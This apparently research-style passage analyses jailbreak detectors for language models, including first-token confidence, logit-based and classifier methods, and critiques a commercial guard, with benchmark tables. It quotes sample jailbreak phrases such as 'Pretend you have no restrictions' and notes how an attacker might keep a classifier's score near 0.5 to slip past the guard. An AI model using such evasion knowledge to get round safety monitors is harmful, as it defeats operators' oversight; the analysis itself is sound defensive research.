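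Services may also round their scores, which hides small differences between prompts, or replace some values. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed that OpenAI hid the probabilities of special tokens and of any chosen token outside the 20 most likely. The claim about special tokens is unverified, but OpenAI's API has used −9999 as a placeholder for the log-probability of a token outside the top 20. One such value could ruin a TokenSAR score. If ten tokens each had a weight of 0.1, the placeholder would add 999.9 to the score, whereas a token with a probability of 0.001 would add about 0.7.

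The same prompt can also get different numbers on different runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. A server may change this order depending on how many requests it is handling. The differences are usually small, but a prompt close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

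An update to the model can cause a larger change in scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. An operator who chose a threshold of 0.6 for the old model might get more false alarms or miss more attacks with the new one. Regularly sending the same test prompts can help reveal such a change.

SusFactor splits long prompts into chunks, scores each one separately and returns the highest score. This prevents an attacker from diluting a jailbreak with pages of harmless text, but it also gives a long benign prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each benign chunk had a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a benign prompt with 20 chunks would be flagged with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The method might also miss an attack split across chunks if each part looks harmless on its own.

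### What hidden reasoning changes

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, which start their answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes out how it works through the request. OpenAI says its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens. Its API does not show them, but developers can ask for a summary.

Such a model may decide whether to comply before it writes the first visible token of its answer. Suppose a jailbreak leads it to comply in 70% of runs and refuse in 30%. After deciding to comply, it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99 and "Sorry" 0.01, and after deciding to refuse, it does the reverse. The average probability of "Sure" over many runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, but the first-token confidence in any single run is 0.99.

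FJD would measure high confidence and let the prompt through, because the model's uncertainty would have moved into the hidden reasoning. MULI might also lose its signal if the model gave refusal words almost no probability once its reasoning had led it to comply. Reasoning might instead make the signal clearer by helping the model recognise harmful requests. Finding out which happens would require tests on reasoning models.

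The first visible token is not always the right one for a detector to read, because some of OpenAI's models can write visible text before or between periods of reasoning. That token may belong to a remark such as "I'll check the logs", which reveals little about whether the model will comply. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI provides a label that separates these remarks from the final answer. A detector could use the label to find the start of the answer, but it would still need token probabilities, which the API does not return when reasoning is on.

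Hidden reasoning would also make first-token detection slower and more expensive. FJD can normally stop a jailbreak after the model calculates one token. With a reasoning model, the operator would have to wait for the reasoning to finish and pay for it, since OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output.

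## How much is lost when logits are cut down to a few probabilities or a label?

The loss depends on which numbers a detector needs. FJD at a temperature of 1 uses only the probability of the most likely first token, so it loses nothing when an API returns only that number. MULI uses a number for every token in the vocabulary and may lose most of its signal. For detectors in between, fairly simple mathematics gives an upper limit on the loss, and two research teams have tried using partial probabilities from GPT models.

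### From logits to probabilities

Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. The logits [10, 9, 1] and [2, 1, −7] differ by 8 at every position, but both give probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001. FJD, SPD and MULI all work from probabilities, so they would treat these two outputs as identical even if the operator could see the logits.

Another kind of detector does use the common amount. It calculates the energy score:

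E = T × ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

At T = 1, the energy score is 10.31 for the logits [10, 9, 1] and 2.31 for [2, 1, −7], so it preserves the difference of 8 between the two sets. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the order.) At this temperature, the score also equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the largest probability, which is 10 + 0.31 for the first set. An operator who has only the probabilities cannot calculate the score, because they don't determine the largest logit.

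Much of the evidence on the energy score comes from image classifiers, where the score helps recognise pictures unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two simpler scores on models that sort pictures into 1,000 classes. The table gives the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, so lower is better.

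| Image classifier | Largest probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

The logarithm of the largest probability worked best on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone on the Swin Transformer. Shijo and colleagues explain this by how each score treats the smaller logits. The energy score adds their contribution to the largest logit, the logarithm of the largest probability subtracts it, and the largest logit alone ignores it.

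Gursoy and Mansard (2026) are more favourable to the energy score in *TriScore*, writing that it beats the largest probability in many large-scale settings because it keeps the overall size of the logits. But they point out that some classes get high logits for almost any image, which adds noise to the score, so their method first subtracts each class's average logit.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to jailbreaks. Candogan and colleagues saw logits drop after an attack, and softmax would remove any part of that drop that was the same for every token. A detector based on the energy score might detect that shared drop. The image results suggest that using the energy score would improve detection on some target models and worsen it on others.

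### Rounded scores

For a safety classifier with two labels, one probability is almost as good as the logits. If p is the probability of "malicious", then ln(p / (1 − p)) is the "malicious" logit minus the "benign" logit. A score of 0.881, for example, gives a difference of 2. Only the logits' overall level is lost, since logits of 2 and 0 give the same score as logits of 12 and 10.

Rounding can lose more information, mostly when scores are near 0 or 1. A score rounded to 0.99 could have been anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to a logit difference of 4.18 to 5.29. A score of 0.50 covers a much narrower range, from −0.02 to 0.02, and a score of 1.00 covers everything above 5.29.

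To take an extreme case, suppose a classifier gives every jailbreak a score of 0.999 and every benign prompt a score of 0.996. Its AUC would be 1. If the service rounds scores to two decimal places, every prompt scores 1.00 and the AUC drops to 0.5.

First-token confidence can have the same problem, because some models' confidence is close to 1 on almost every prompt. Chen and colleagues compare a benign prompt with an AutoDAN jailbreak on the smaller Llama 2. At a temperature of 1, the confidence was 0.9999777 for the benign prompt and 0.9999807 for the jailbreak, so the benign prompt looked slightly more suspicious. At a temperature of 1.25, the values were 0.9998197 and 0.9998046, so the jailbreak correctly looked more suspicious. Rounded to four decimal places, the two prompts would tie at both temperatures.

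### Merging tokens into labels

Suppose an operator wants to compare a model's output before and after a change to the prompt, but can see only a label for the first token and not the token itself. Say there are four possible first tokens, "Sure", "Sorry", "The" and "I", with these probabilities:

| | Sure | Sorry | The | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (before) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q (after) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

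The KL divergence from P to Q is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about 0.253 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The last two tokens add nothing because their probabilities are the same in P and Q.

If "Sure" and "Sorry" share one label and "The" and "I" share another, both distributions become (0.8, 0.2) and the divergence between them is zero. The labels don't show that the model has become four times as likely to refuse.

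A result called the data processing inequality says that this kind of step can never increase the divergence. If f is any fixed rule that turns outcomes into other outcomes, such as tokens into labels, then

KL(f(P)‖f(Q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

The chain rule for KL divergence gives the exact loss. The original divergence equals the divergence between the labels plus the average divergence within the labels, weighted by each label's probability under P. Within the first label, P splits 0.875 to 0.125 between "Sure" and "Sorry", and Q splits evenly. The divergence between these splits is 0.316, so the first label contributes 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.253. Within the second label, both distributions split evenly, so the divergence is zero. All of the original divergence in this example was therefore within the first label.

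Two labels can keep most of the divergence if they separate the tokens whose probabilities change. For example, with one label for "Sorry" and another for everything else, P becomes (0.1, 0.9) and Q becomes (0.4, 0.6). The divergence is then 0.226, or 89% of the original.

### Reducing a score to yes or no

The same inequality applies to detectors. Here P is the distribution of a model's full output over jailbreaks, and Q is its distribution over benign prompts. No calculation an operator performs on the full output can increase the KL divergence between the two distributions.

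An operator who has every logit can discard most of them and run any detector that needs only a few. The best possible detector with full access is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector with partial access, at any false-positive rate. But a particular detector trained on a few hundred examples might do better with fewer numbers because it has less noise to learn from.

FJD's published results show how much a score can lose when it becomes a flag. A flag separates a jailbreak from a benign prompt only if it is on for the jailbreak and off for the benign prompt. If it is the same for both, the ranking is a coin toss. The AUC of a flag therefore works out to

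AUC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2

The error rates that Chen and colleagues report give the flag an AUC of about 0.73 against AutoDAN on the smaller Vicuna, compared with 0.80 for the score. On the smaller Llama 2, the AUC falls from 0.96 for the score to 0.90 for the flag. With only the flag, the operator also can't choose a stricter threshold later, which may matter more in practice.

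### Changing the temperature with only the top few probabilities

FJD usually recalculates the first-token confidence at a temperature other than 1, and this depends on tokens that an API may not show. At a temperature of 1, each probability is proportional to exp(z), so exp(z / T) is proportional to p^(1/T). The confidence at temperature T is therefore

p₁^(1/T) / (V + H)

where p₁ is the largest probability, V is the sum of p^(1/T) over the visible tokens and H is the same sum over the hidden ones.

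The operator can find limits on H but cannot calculate it exactly. The hidden probabilities add up to h, which is 1 minus the sum of the visible ones, and none of the n hidden tokens is more likely than the least likely visible token.

Above a temperature of 1, the power 1/T is less than 1, which makes small probabilities count for more. H is then largest when all the hidden tokens are equally likely, at n × (h / n)^(1/T). It is smallest when as few tokens as possible share the hidden probability. If h is no larger than the least likely visible probability, one token can have all of it, and the smallest H is h^(1/T). Below a temperature of 1, equally likely tokens give the smallest H, and concentrating the probability in as few tokens as possible gives the largest. At exactly 1, H is always h.

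For example, an API for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might return five probabilities, one of 0.90 and four of 0.0225. They add up to 0.99, which leaves h = 0.01 for the hidden tokens. At a temperature of 2, the square roots of the returned probabilities add up to V = 0.949 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.549. The same sum for the hidden tokens, H, is 0.1 if one token has all the remaining probability and 31.6 if all 99,995 share it equally. The confidence can therefore be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.575. At a temperature of 0.5, it is between 0.9974 and 0.9975, so the hidden tokens hardly affect it.

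Chen and colleagues chose a different temperature for each target model. The table applies these temperatures to the same five probabilities.

| Target model | FJD's temperature | Possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.25 | 0.675 to 0.809 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1.98 | 0.031 to 0.580 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 1.47 | 0.314 to 0.729 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 0.35 | 0.9999 |
| Guanaco (7B) | 1.24 | 0.689 to 0.813 |
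| Guanaco (13B) | 0.79 | 0.961 to 0.964 |

Four of the six temperatures are above 1, where the hidden 1% of probability can make a large difference. If the ranges for two prompts overlap, the operator may not be able to tell which prompt has the lower confidence.

An operator can avoid the problem by leaving the temperature at 1, where FJD needs only the largest probability. This probably lowers the AUC only slightly on the smaller models, where changing the temperature added at most 0.05 once the instruction was in place. The loss could be larger on the larger Llama 2, whose best temperature was almost 2.

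### What the hidden tokens cost other detectors

Five probabilities fill in only a tenth of each row of SPD's table. In the example above, the sixth most likely token could have a probability anywhere from 0.01 down to 0.0000001, so its entry could be anywhere from 4.6 to 16.1.

MULI probably loses the most information, because the unlikely refusal words it relies on would often be outside the top five. The operator would know only that "Cannot" has a probability of at most 0.01, so its log-odds could be −4.6 or anything lower.

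In image classifiers, low-ranked logits can also contain useful information. Shijo and colleagues sorted each picture's 1,000 logits from largest to smallest and tested how well each rank separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. On Eva, the 190th and 900th largest logits worked about as well as the largest, while the second and 350th worked badly. But on ResNet-50d, the 350th worked well. An API that returned only the top five logits would hide all the useful ranks except the first.

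### Estimating the missing probabilities

The hidden tokens probably share the remaining probability unevenly, with no single token holding all of it. An operator could assume a more realistic distribution and use it to estimate the missing probabilities. Glimpse, a 2025 method by Guangsheng Bao and colleagues, does this for a different task, detecting text written by a language model. It estimates a full distribution from the few probabilities that an API returns, for example by assuming that probability falls by a constant ratio from each token to the next most likely one.

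How well this would work for FJD depends on the temperature. In the running example, suppose the temperature is 2 and each hidden token has 31% of the probability of the one before it, which makes the hidden probabilities add up to 0.01. The confidence is then 0.547. If a hidden token's probability is instead inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), the confidence is 0.044. Both assumptions are consistent with everything the API returned. At a temperature of 1.25, the two estimates are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.72.

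An operator could use an open model, where the whole distribution is visible, to check which shape fits better, but a hosted model might behave differently.

Whatever shape the operator chooses for the tail, estimating it adds no information about the prompt. This follows from the data processing inequality, because the operator calculates the estimated probabilities from the visible ones. If a jailbreak and a benign prompt have the same five visible probabilities, they get the same estimated tail and the same score. Estimation does let the operator use a formula that needs a full distribution, but it would not help MULI, because a curve over ranks doesn't show which hidden token is "Cannot".

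### Tests with partial probabilities

Candogan and colleagues tested a version of SPD that uses only the five most likely tokens at each position. They ran it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, where they could compare it with the full method.

| Target model | Version of SPD | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Top 50 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| | Top 5 | 100% | 0.5% |
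| Vicuna (13B) | Top 50 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| | Top 5 | 78.9% | 14.1% |

The paper's description of the loss as slight is fair for Llama 2 but not for Vicuna, where the number of missed attacks rose from 55 to 185 out of 875.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer tokens at each position, because the top-five version also reads 25 positions of the answer instead of five. The extra positions may have made up for some of the loss, but the operator has to wait for 25 tokens before deciding. They also contain new information, so the slight improvement on Llama 2 does not contradict the data processing inequality.

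The other change probably made the results worse. The full version calculates probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but the top-five version calculates them from the five logits alone, so it loses how much probability the other tokens had. Suppose that, for one prompt, the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and four of 0.0225, leaving 0.01 for all other tokens. For another prompt, the top five have exactly half those probabilities, leaving 0.505. The second output is much less certain, which is the pattern that Candogan and colleagues associate with attacks. The top-five version gives both prompts the same five probabilities, 0.909 and four of 0.023.

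If an API returns true log-probabilities, the operator can leave the visible probabilities as they are and add a column to the table for 1 minus their sum, which is the total probability of the missing tokens. Running this version on Vicuna with the original five positions would show how much of the loss comes from those missing tokens.

If an API returns only one candidate per position, the recalculation fails completely. The single probability becomes 1 for every prompt.

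The GPT models are the more realistic test because the operator can't get their full logits and has to use the top-five version. Candogan and colleagues trained and tested that version separately on each model.

| Target model | Prompts | Training examples | Test examples | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 95 | 100 | 71% |
| | AutoDAN | 100 | 150 | 98% |
| | AlpacaEval (benign) | 400 | 400 | 13% |
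| | QNLI (benign) | 500 | 500 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| | AutoDAN | 6 | 25 | 100% |
| | AlpacaEval (benign) | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| | QNLI (benign) | 100 | 100 | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GCG | 160 | 400 | 96.3% |
| | PAIR | 20 | 100 | 71% |
| | AlpacaEval (benign) | 400 | 400 | 16.5% |
| | QNLI (benign) | 500 | 500 | 10.8% |

Overall, the detector caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4 figures come from only 40 attacks. For GCG, the detector caught nine of 15 attacks (60%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 84%.

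The false alarms are a more serious problem. The detector flagged between 10% and 13% of benign prompts overall, which would be far too many for most chatbots. On GPT-4, Self Defense, which asks the language model whether an answer is harmful, flagged only 2% of the AlpacaEval prompts and none of the QNLI prompts, but it also missed more attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, Self Defense did worse than SPD, flagging 35% of the AlpacaEval prompts and 25% of the QNLI prompts.

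These results show that five probabilities per position contain a useful signal, but outside researchers can't measure how much was lost because only OpenAI can run the full version on these models.

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on GPT-3.5 using the probabilities its API returned. They created the attacks on open models and kept the ones that also worked on GPT-3.5. The table shows the AUC for each source of attacks and includes Llama 3, whose logits are all visible, for comparison.

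| Model used to create the attacks | FJD on GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 | FJD on Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.955 | 0.894 | 0.877 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Guanaco (7B) | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.935 |

FJD did better on GPT-3.5 than on Llama 3, despite having less access to GPT-3.5. This fits the argument that FJD needs only one probability at a temperature of 1, although the set of successful attacks probably differed between the two models. Chen and colleagues do not give the temperature they used for GPT-3.5. If it was above 1, they would have needed some way to deal with the hidden tokens.

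Attacks made on another model may also be easier to detect than attacks made for the target, because the attacker couldn't adjust them to it. Someone who attacks GPT-3.5 directly and can see its log-probabilities might leave a weaker signal.

Reading more of the answer does not dependably make up for seeing fewer tokens at each position, at least for a detector that takes a simple average. Chen and colleagues averaged the confidence over the first one to ten tokens on three open models. This helped with some attacks, but detection of AutoDAN got much worse on all three models. SPD may do better because it learns how much weight to give each position.

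### When the proxy is a separate classifier

The data processing inequality applies only to what an operator can calculate from the target model's logits. That includes a rounded score, a top-five list, a merged label and an estimated tail, because anyone with the full logits could produce them.

The inequality does not cover a separate safety classifier, because the classifier's input is the prompt's text, not the target model's logits. Suppose a harmless coding question and the Developer Mode prompt produce the same first-token probabilities on the target model. A detector given only those probabilities cannot tell the two prompts apart, but a safety classifier might, because their texts are completely different.

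However, the classifier does not measure how the target model will respond. It could therefore do better or worse than a detector with access to every logit, and the inequality does not determine which.

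## Can a separate classifier's scores stand in for the model's output distribution?

OxideShield's JailbreakDetectionGuard replaces the target model's output distribution with the label probabilities of a separate safety classifier. The rationale comes from research on language models, but a safety classifier doesn't answer prompts, so its output can't show whether the target model is about to comply. If the software works exactly as documented, it probably flags many harmless prompts. Setting a threshold on the classifier's jailbreak score is simpler and supported by much better evidence.

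### How the guard works

A company called Toasteez Limited develops the OxideShield toolkit, according to OxideShield (2026). Some of its detectors are free, but JailbreakDetectionGuard requires a paid licence. The documentation describes five steps:

1. Run a safety classifier on the prompt. Its label probabilities are P.
2. Put "Sure, here is" in front of the prompt and run the classifier again. The new probabilities are Q.
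3. Do the same with "Of course! Here's" and with "Absolutely,".
4. Calculate KL(P‖Q) for each of the three openings and take the average.
5. Flag the prompt as a jailbreak if the average is below 0.05.

The reasoning is that a successful jailbreak has already put the model into "affirmative mode", so adding another affirmative phrase should change its output little. The same phrase should change the output a lot after a benign prompt, which hasn't put the model into that mode.

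Operators can choose the classifier, replace the openings and change the threshold. The simplest classifier looks for keywords and takes less than a millisecond per prompt. One built on BERT, a small language model that analyses text instead of writing it, takes about 10 to 50 milliseconds. OxideShield's suggested thresholds are 0.01 for fewer false alarms and 0.1 to catch more jailbreaks.

The guard calculates two other measures of the difference between P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M:

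JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), so a zero probability cannot make it infinite. The Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σᵢ √(PᵢQᵢ), measures how much the two distributions overlap. KL divergence remains the main measure, and the 0.05 threshold applies to it.

### How it differs from Free Jailbreak Detection

OxideShield credits the method to a paper by "Vetter et al." with almost the same title as the FJD paper. Chen and colleagues wrote the FJD paper, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, and none of its six authors is named Vetter. More importantly, OxideShield's method differs from the one in the FJD paper.

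| | FJD | JailbreakDetectionGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Text added in front of the prompt | An instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant." | The start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" |
| Distribution | The target model's first token | A separate classifier's labels |
| Statistic | The largest probability, after temperature scaling | The average KL divergence between the labels with and without the added text |
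| Sign of a jailbreak | Low confidence | A small change |
| Extra computation | Almost none | Four runs of the classifier |

FJD always runs the prompt with the instruction, so it does not measure a change. The FJD paper uses KL divergence only to train the learned version of the instruction.

The word "affirmative" may have caused confusion. Chen and colleagues call their added sentence an affirmative instruction because it affirms what the model can already do, whereas OxideShield's openings are affirmative in the ordinary sense of agreeing to a request.

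The guard's behavior resembles what Chen and colleagues describe in their attention-based explanation of FJD, where the added instruction affects benign prompts more than jailbreaks. If that explanation is right, a small change in the target model's output could be a sign of a jailbreak, but the guard's scores come from a different model.

The guard also puts the opening "Sure, here is" before the prompt, whereas a language model that complies writes it after the prompt, at the start of its own answer. For example, one of the documentation's sample prompts, "Pretend you have no restrictions", becomes "Sure, here is Pretend you have no restrictions".

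*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) stays closer to the idea of an affirmative mode. Its detector compares the log-probabilities that a language model gives to agreeing and refusing openings. If a model gives "Sure, here is" a log-probability of −2 and "Sorry, I can't" one of −5, the agreeing opening is e³, or about 20, times as likely. This comparison measures the model's own tendency to comply, but it requires log-probabilities, which the operator doesn't have.

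### Does a small change indicate a jailbreak?

Adding "Sure, here is" to a safety classifier's input shows how much those three words change its judgement of the text. The classifier has no affirmative mode for the prefix to reveal, and the result is the same whichever target model the operator uses.

Two examples show what can go wrong. Suppose the classifier has two labels, "benign" and "jailbreak". It gives a harmless question a jailbreak score of 0.10, which rises to 0.15 when any of the three openings is added in front. It gives a role-play jailbreak a score of 0.40, which rises to 0.60 with an opening added.

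| | P (benign, jailbreak) | Q (benign, jailbreak) | KL(P‖Q) | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.011 | Flagged |
| Role-play jailbreak | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.081 | Allowed |

For the harmless question, the calculation is 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.85) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.15), which is 0.0514 − 0.0405, or about 0.011. The guard flags this question, which the classifier scored as 90% likely to be benign, and allows the prompt with four times its jailbreak score.

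Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that flags the jailbreak also flags the harmless question. The other two measures don't help either. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.003 for the question and 0.020 for the jailbreak, and the Bhattacharyya distances match these values to three decimal places.

These numbers are invented, and a real classifier might react differently. But the problem is likely because KL divergence compares probabilities, and when a classifier is nearly certain, even a fairly large change in its logits hardly changes its probabilities. The next table assumes that an opening always adds 1 to the difference between the "jailbreak" and "benign" logits.

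| Jailbreak score without the opening | With the opening | KL(P‖Q) | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.007 | Flagged |
| 0.10 | 0.232 | 0.059 | Allowed |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.120 | Allowed |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.035 | Flagged |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.004 | Flagged |

Here the guard flags prompts when the classifier is confident, whatever the label. It allows the uncertain cases, which most need a closer look. A good classifier is confident that most everyday questions are benign, so the guard would flag most of them.

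For a prompt with a jailbreak score of 0.01 to pass, the opening "Sure, here is" would have to raise the score to about 0.08 or lower it to about 0.00002. In practice, a harmless question might pass only if the opening raised its score about eightfold. An attacker who knew the rule could also look for wording that keeps the score near 0.5.

The keyword classifier may have a worse problem, because P and Q could be identical for every prompt if its list contains none of the words in the openings. The divergence would then be zero, and the guard would flag every prompt. The classifier might avoid this by counting words like "sure" or by adjusting for text length, but the documentation doesn't explain how it turns keywords into probabilities.

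The formula also assumes that the label probabilities add up to one, but they may not if the classifier scores each label separately. If two scores rose from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2, the formula would give −0.16. That is below the threshold, so the guard would flag the prompt even though both scores had changed noticeably.

The developers would presumably notice if their product blocked almost every prompt, so the software may have another condition, such as a minimum jailbreak score. The documentation does not describe one, and its flow chart goes directly from the average divergence to the decision. The guard is also missing from the index of OxideShield's public library. The documentation alone is not enough to determine how the product behaves.

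A minimum score would prevent many of the false alarms, but the divergence might then add little. If the minimum were 0.5, the guard would flag the prompts in the table that score 0.90 and 0.99 and allow the rest. A threshold of 0.8 on the score alone would flag the same prompts with one run of the classifier instead of four.

### The case for the design

The guard's main advantage is that it needs nothing from the target model, so an operator can use it with a hosted model that returns only text, or with a reasoning model whose first visible token reveals little. It can also block a prompt before the target model runs, whereas FJD can only work after the target model has calculated its first token. The guard needs very little memory when it uses the keyword classifier.

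These advantages come from using a separate classifier, so the classifier's plain score has them too. The KL step is therefore justified only if it adds information beyond that score.

The guard uses the classifier's output on four texts instead of one, so it could separate prompts that a score threshold would treat alike. Suppose two prompts both have a jailbreak score of 0.40. Adding an opening before each prompt raises the first score to 0.60 and the second to 0.41. The KL divergence between the classifier's outputs with and without the opening is 0.081 for the first prompt and 0.0002 for the second.

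A classifier's scores may also change less for some jailbreaks, because the prompt already contains words that the guard adds. Chen and colleagues reproduce an AutoDAN prompt that tells the model to start its responses with "Sure, here is how to", followed by the request. If the classifier has already taken this phrase into account, its scores may hardly change when the guard adds part of it again. Putting the same words in front of a harmless question might change the scores more, because they would be new there.

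If that is right, the divergence might be useful alongside the jailbreak score. An operator could train a small model on labelled examples to weight the two numbers, which would also avoid assuming that a small change always means a jailbreak.

However, a small change might just mean that the prompt is long. 0DIN's SusFactor classifier averages the values it calculates for all the tokens in a text. In a classifier like this, a four-token opening supplies a quarter of the average when it comes before a 12-token question, but 1% before a 396-token jailbreak. These fractions are only a rough guide, since each token's values also depend on the other tokens, but the opening would probably matter less in a longer text.

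Jailbreaks are often much longer than ordinary questions, so the guard could do well in a test just by flagging long inputs. It would then flag long emails, contracts and reports when people started using it.

### Using the classifier's score directly

The same toolkit, OxideShield, includes a simpler detector called *MLClassifierGuard*. It scores each text on four labels: "safe", "injection", "jailbreak" and "leak" (an attempt to extract hidden instructions or training data). By default, it blocks the text if any label other than "safe" scores above a threshold.

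In the worked examples, a threshold of 0.3 on the jailbreak score would flag the role-play jailbreak and allow the harmless question. This check would take one run of the classifier. OxideShield's *Security Guards Overview* lists under 25 milliseconds for this detector.

A plain score is also easier to interpret. A high score means the classifier classified the text as similar to the attacks it was trained on, and the label indicates which type. An operator can check this by reading the prompt. A small KL divergence is harder to check because it could mean that the prompt is a jailbreak, obviously harmless, or long.

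The score still does not measure the target model's response, but an operator may not need it to. When 0DIN built a test from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks and harmless prompts, it left out attacks that had failed against their target models. 0DIN argues that labelling these attacks benign would be wrong because a failed jailbreak still contains a harmful request that a detector should flag.

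The classifier's score depends less on the target model than FJD's confidence values do. If the operator replaces Llama 2 with Vicuna, the classifier's score for a given prompt stays the same, but FJD's confidence values change, so the operator has to choose a new temperature and threshold for FJD. However, the operator can't tell from the classifier's score whether the new model is easier to jailbreak.

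### How accurate are stand-alone safety classifiers?

0DIN compared SusFactor with several other classifiers on two sets of prompts. The JailbreakBench set had 100 benign prompts and 338 successful attacks from GCG, PAIR and DSN (which tries to suppress refusals). WildGuardTest had 1,699 prompts, including 455 harmless ones that resemble attacks. Every classifier used a threshold of 0.5 or its own yes-or-no verdict.

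| Classifier | JailbreakBench attacks caught | JailbreakBench benign prompts flagged | WildGuardTest harmful prompts caught | WildGuardTest benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.8% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.9% | 23.0% | 65.1% | 3.8% |
| Mistral's moderation service | 92.3% | 39.0% | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| SusFactor | 87.9% | 9.0% | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 76.3% | 4.0% | 27.6% | 9.8% |
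| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.2% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 8.5% |

0DIN makes SusFactor, so these results are independent for the other five classifiers but not for SusFactor. The choice of test may also favor WildGuard and SusFactor. WildGuardTest comes from the same project as WildGuard, and SusFactor's training data included prompts from WildJailbreak, which 0DIN describes as having the same distribution as WildGuardTest.

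No classifier in the table did best on every measure. WildGuard missed about four of the 338 attacks on JailbreakBench, but it flagged almost half of the benign prompts. JailbreakBench's benign prompts deliberately cover topics close to its harmful ones, so this rate would probably be lower on everyday questions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged few of the same benign prompts but missed almost a quarter of the attacks.

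Prompt Guard 2's results also depend heavily on the type of attack. It missed about 2% of DSN attacks, which contain recognisably odd text, and about 80% of PAIR attacks, which a language model writes in ordinary English. Its AUC was 0.946 on JailbreakBench but only 0.657 on WildGuardTest. The classifier is designed to detect attack techniques, so it can miss a harmful request in natural language.

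Training data can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *SusFactor* (Silverstein, Golub and colleagues) describes a classifier trained on public data and attacks that security researchers submitted to 0DIN. The submitted attacks made up 3,426 of about 69,000 training examples. A version that 0DIN trained without them missed 77.5% of JailbreakBench attacks, up from 12.1%, and 86.3% of GCG attacks. A low score may therefore mean only that the classifier's training data had nothing similar.

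0DIN tested Llama Guard 3, so its figures don't show how the newer Llama Guard 4 performs. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, has also tested guardrail models on three open datasets in partnership with NVIDIA, but describes the analysis as independent. Its main measure is the average F1 score for detecting unsafe content, a broader task than detecting jailbreaks.

F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a test contains far more attacks than benign prompts, F1 can be high even when the detector flags many of the benign ones. On 0DIN's JailbreakBench set, Llama Guard 3 caught 314 attacks, missed 24 and flagged 23 of the 100 benign prompts, which gives an F1 score of 0.93.

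Vendors' own figures need similar care. OxideShield's *Benchmarks* claims an F1 score of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 3.2% for the toolkit as a whole, with no separate result for JailbreakDetectionGuard. One of the four datasets is OxideShield's own and has just over 70 samples. The page also lists the same F1 score for Llama Guard 3.

Stand-alone classifiers may do much better when a developer trains them for a particular purpose. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, by the company's own figures, its first set of such classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. These classifiers check both the prompt and the answer, and Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

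### Testing the methods on the same prompts

The guard replaces FJD's target model with a classifier, and it replaces a value from a single run with the change between runs. A useful experiment would test each change separately, which requires four detectors, one for each combination.

| | Value from a single run | Change after adding an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | FJD | KL divergence between first-token distributions |
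| Safety classifier | Jailbreak score | JailbreakDetectionGuard |

The target should be an open model, so that researchers can read all of its logits. They would collect several types of jailbreak that succeed against it, along with ordinary questions, harmless role-play and long benign documents. Each detector would then score all of these prompts. Both classifier-based detectors would have to use the same classifier, because a better classifier could otherwise make the KL method look better than it is.

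The experiment would need at least three controls:

- **Length.** Comparing jailbreaks with benign prompts of similar length would show whether the KL methods merely detect long texts.
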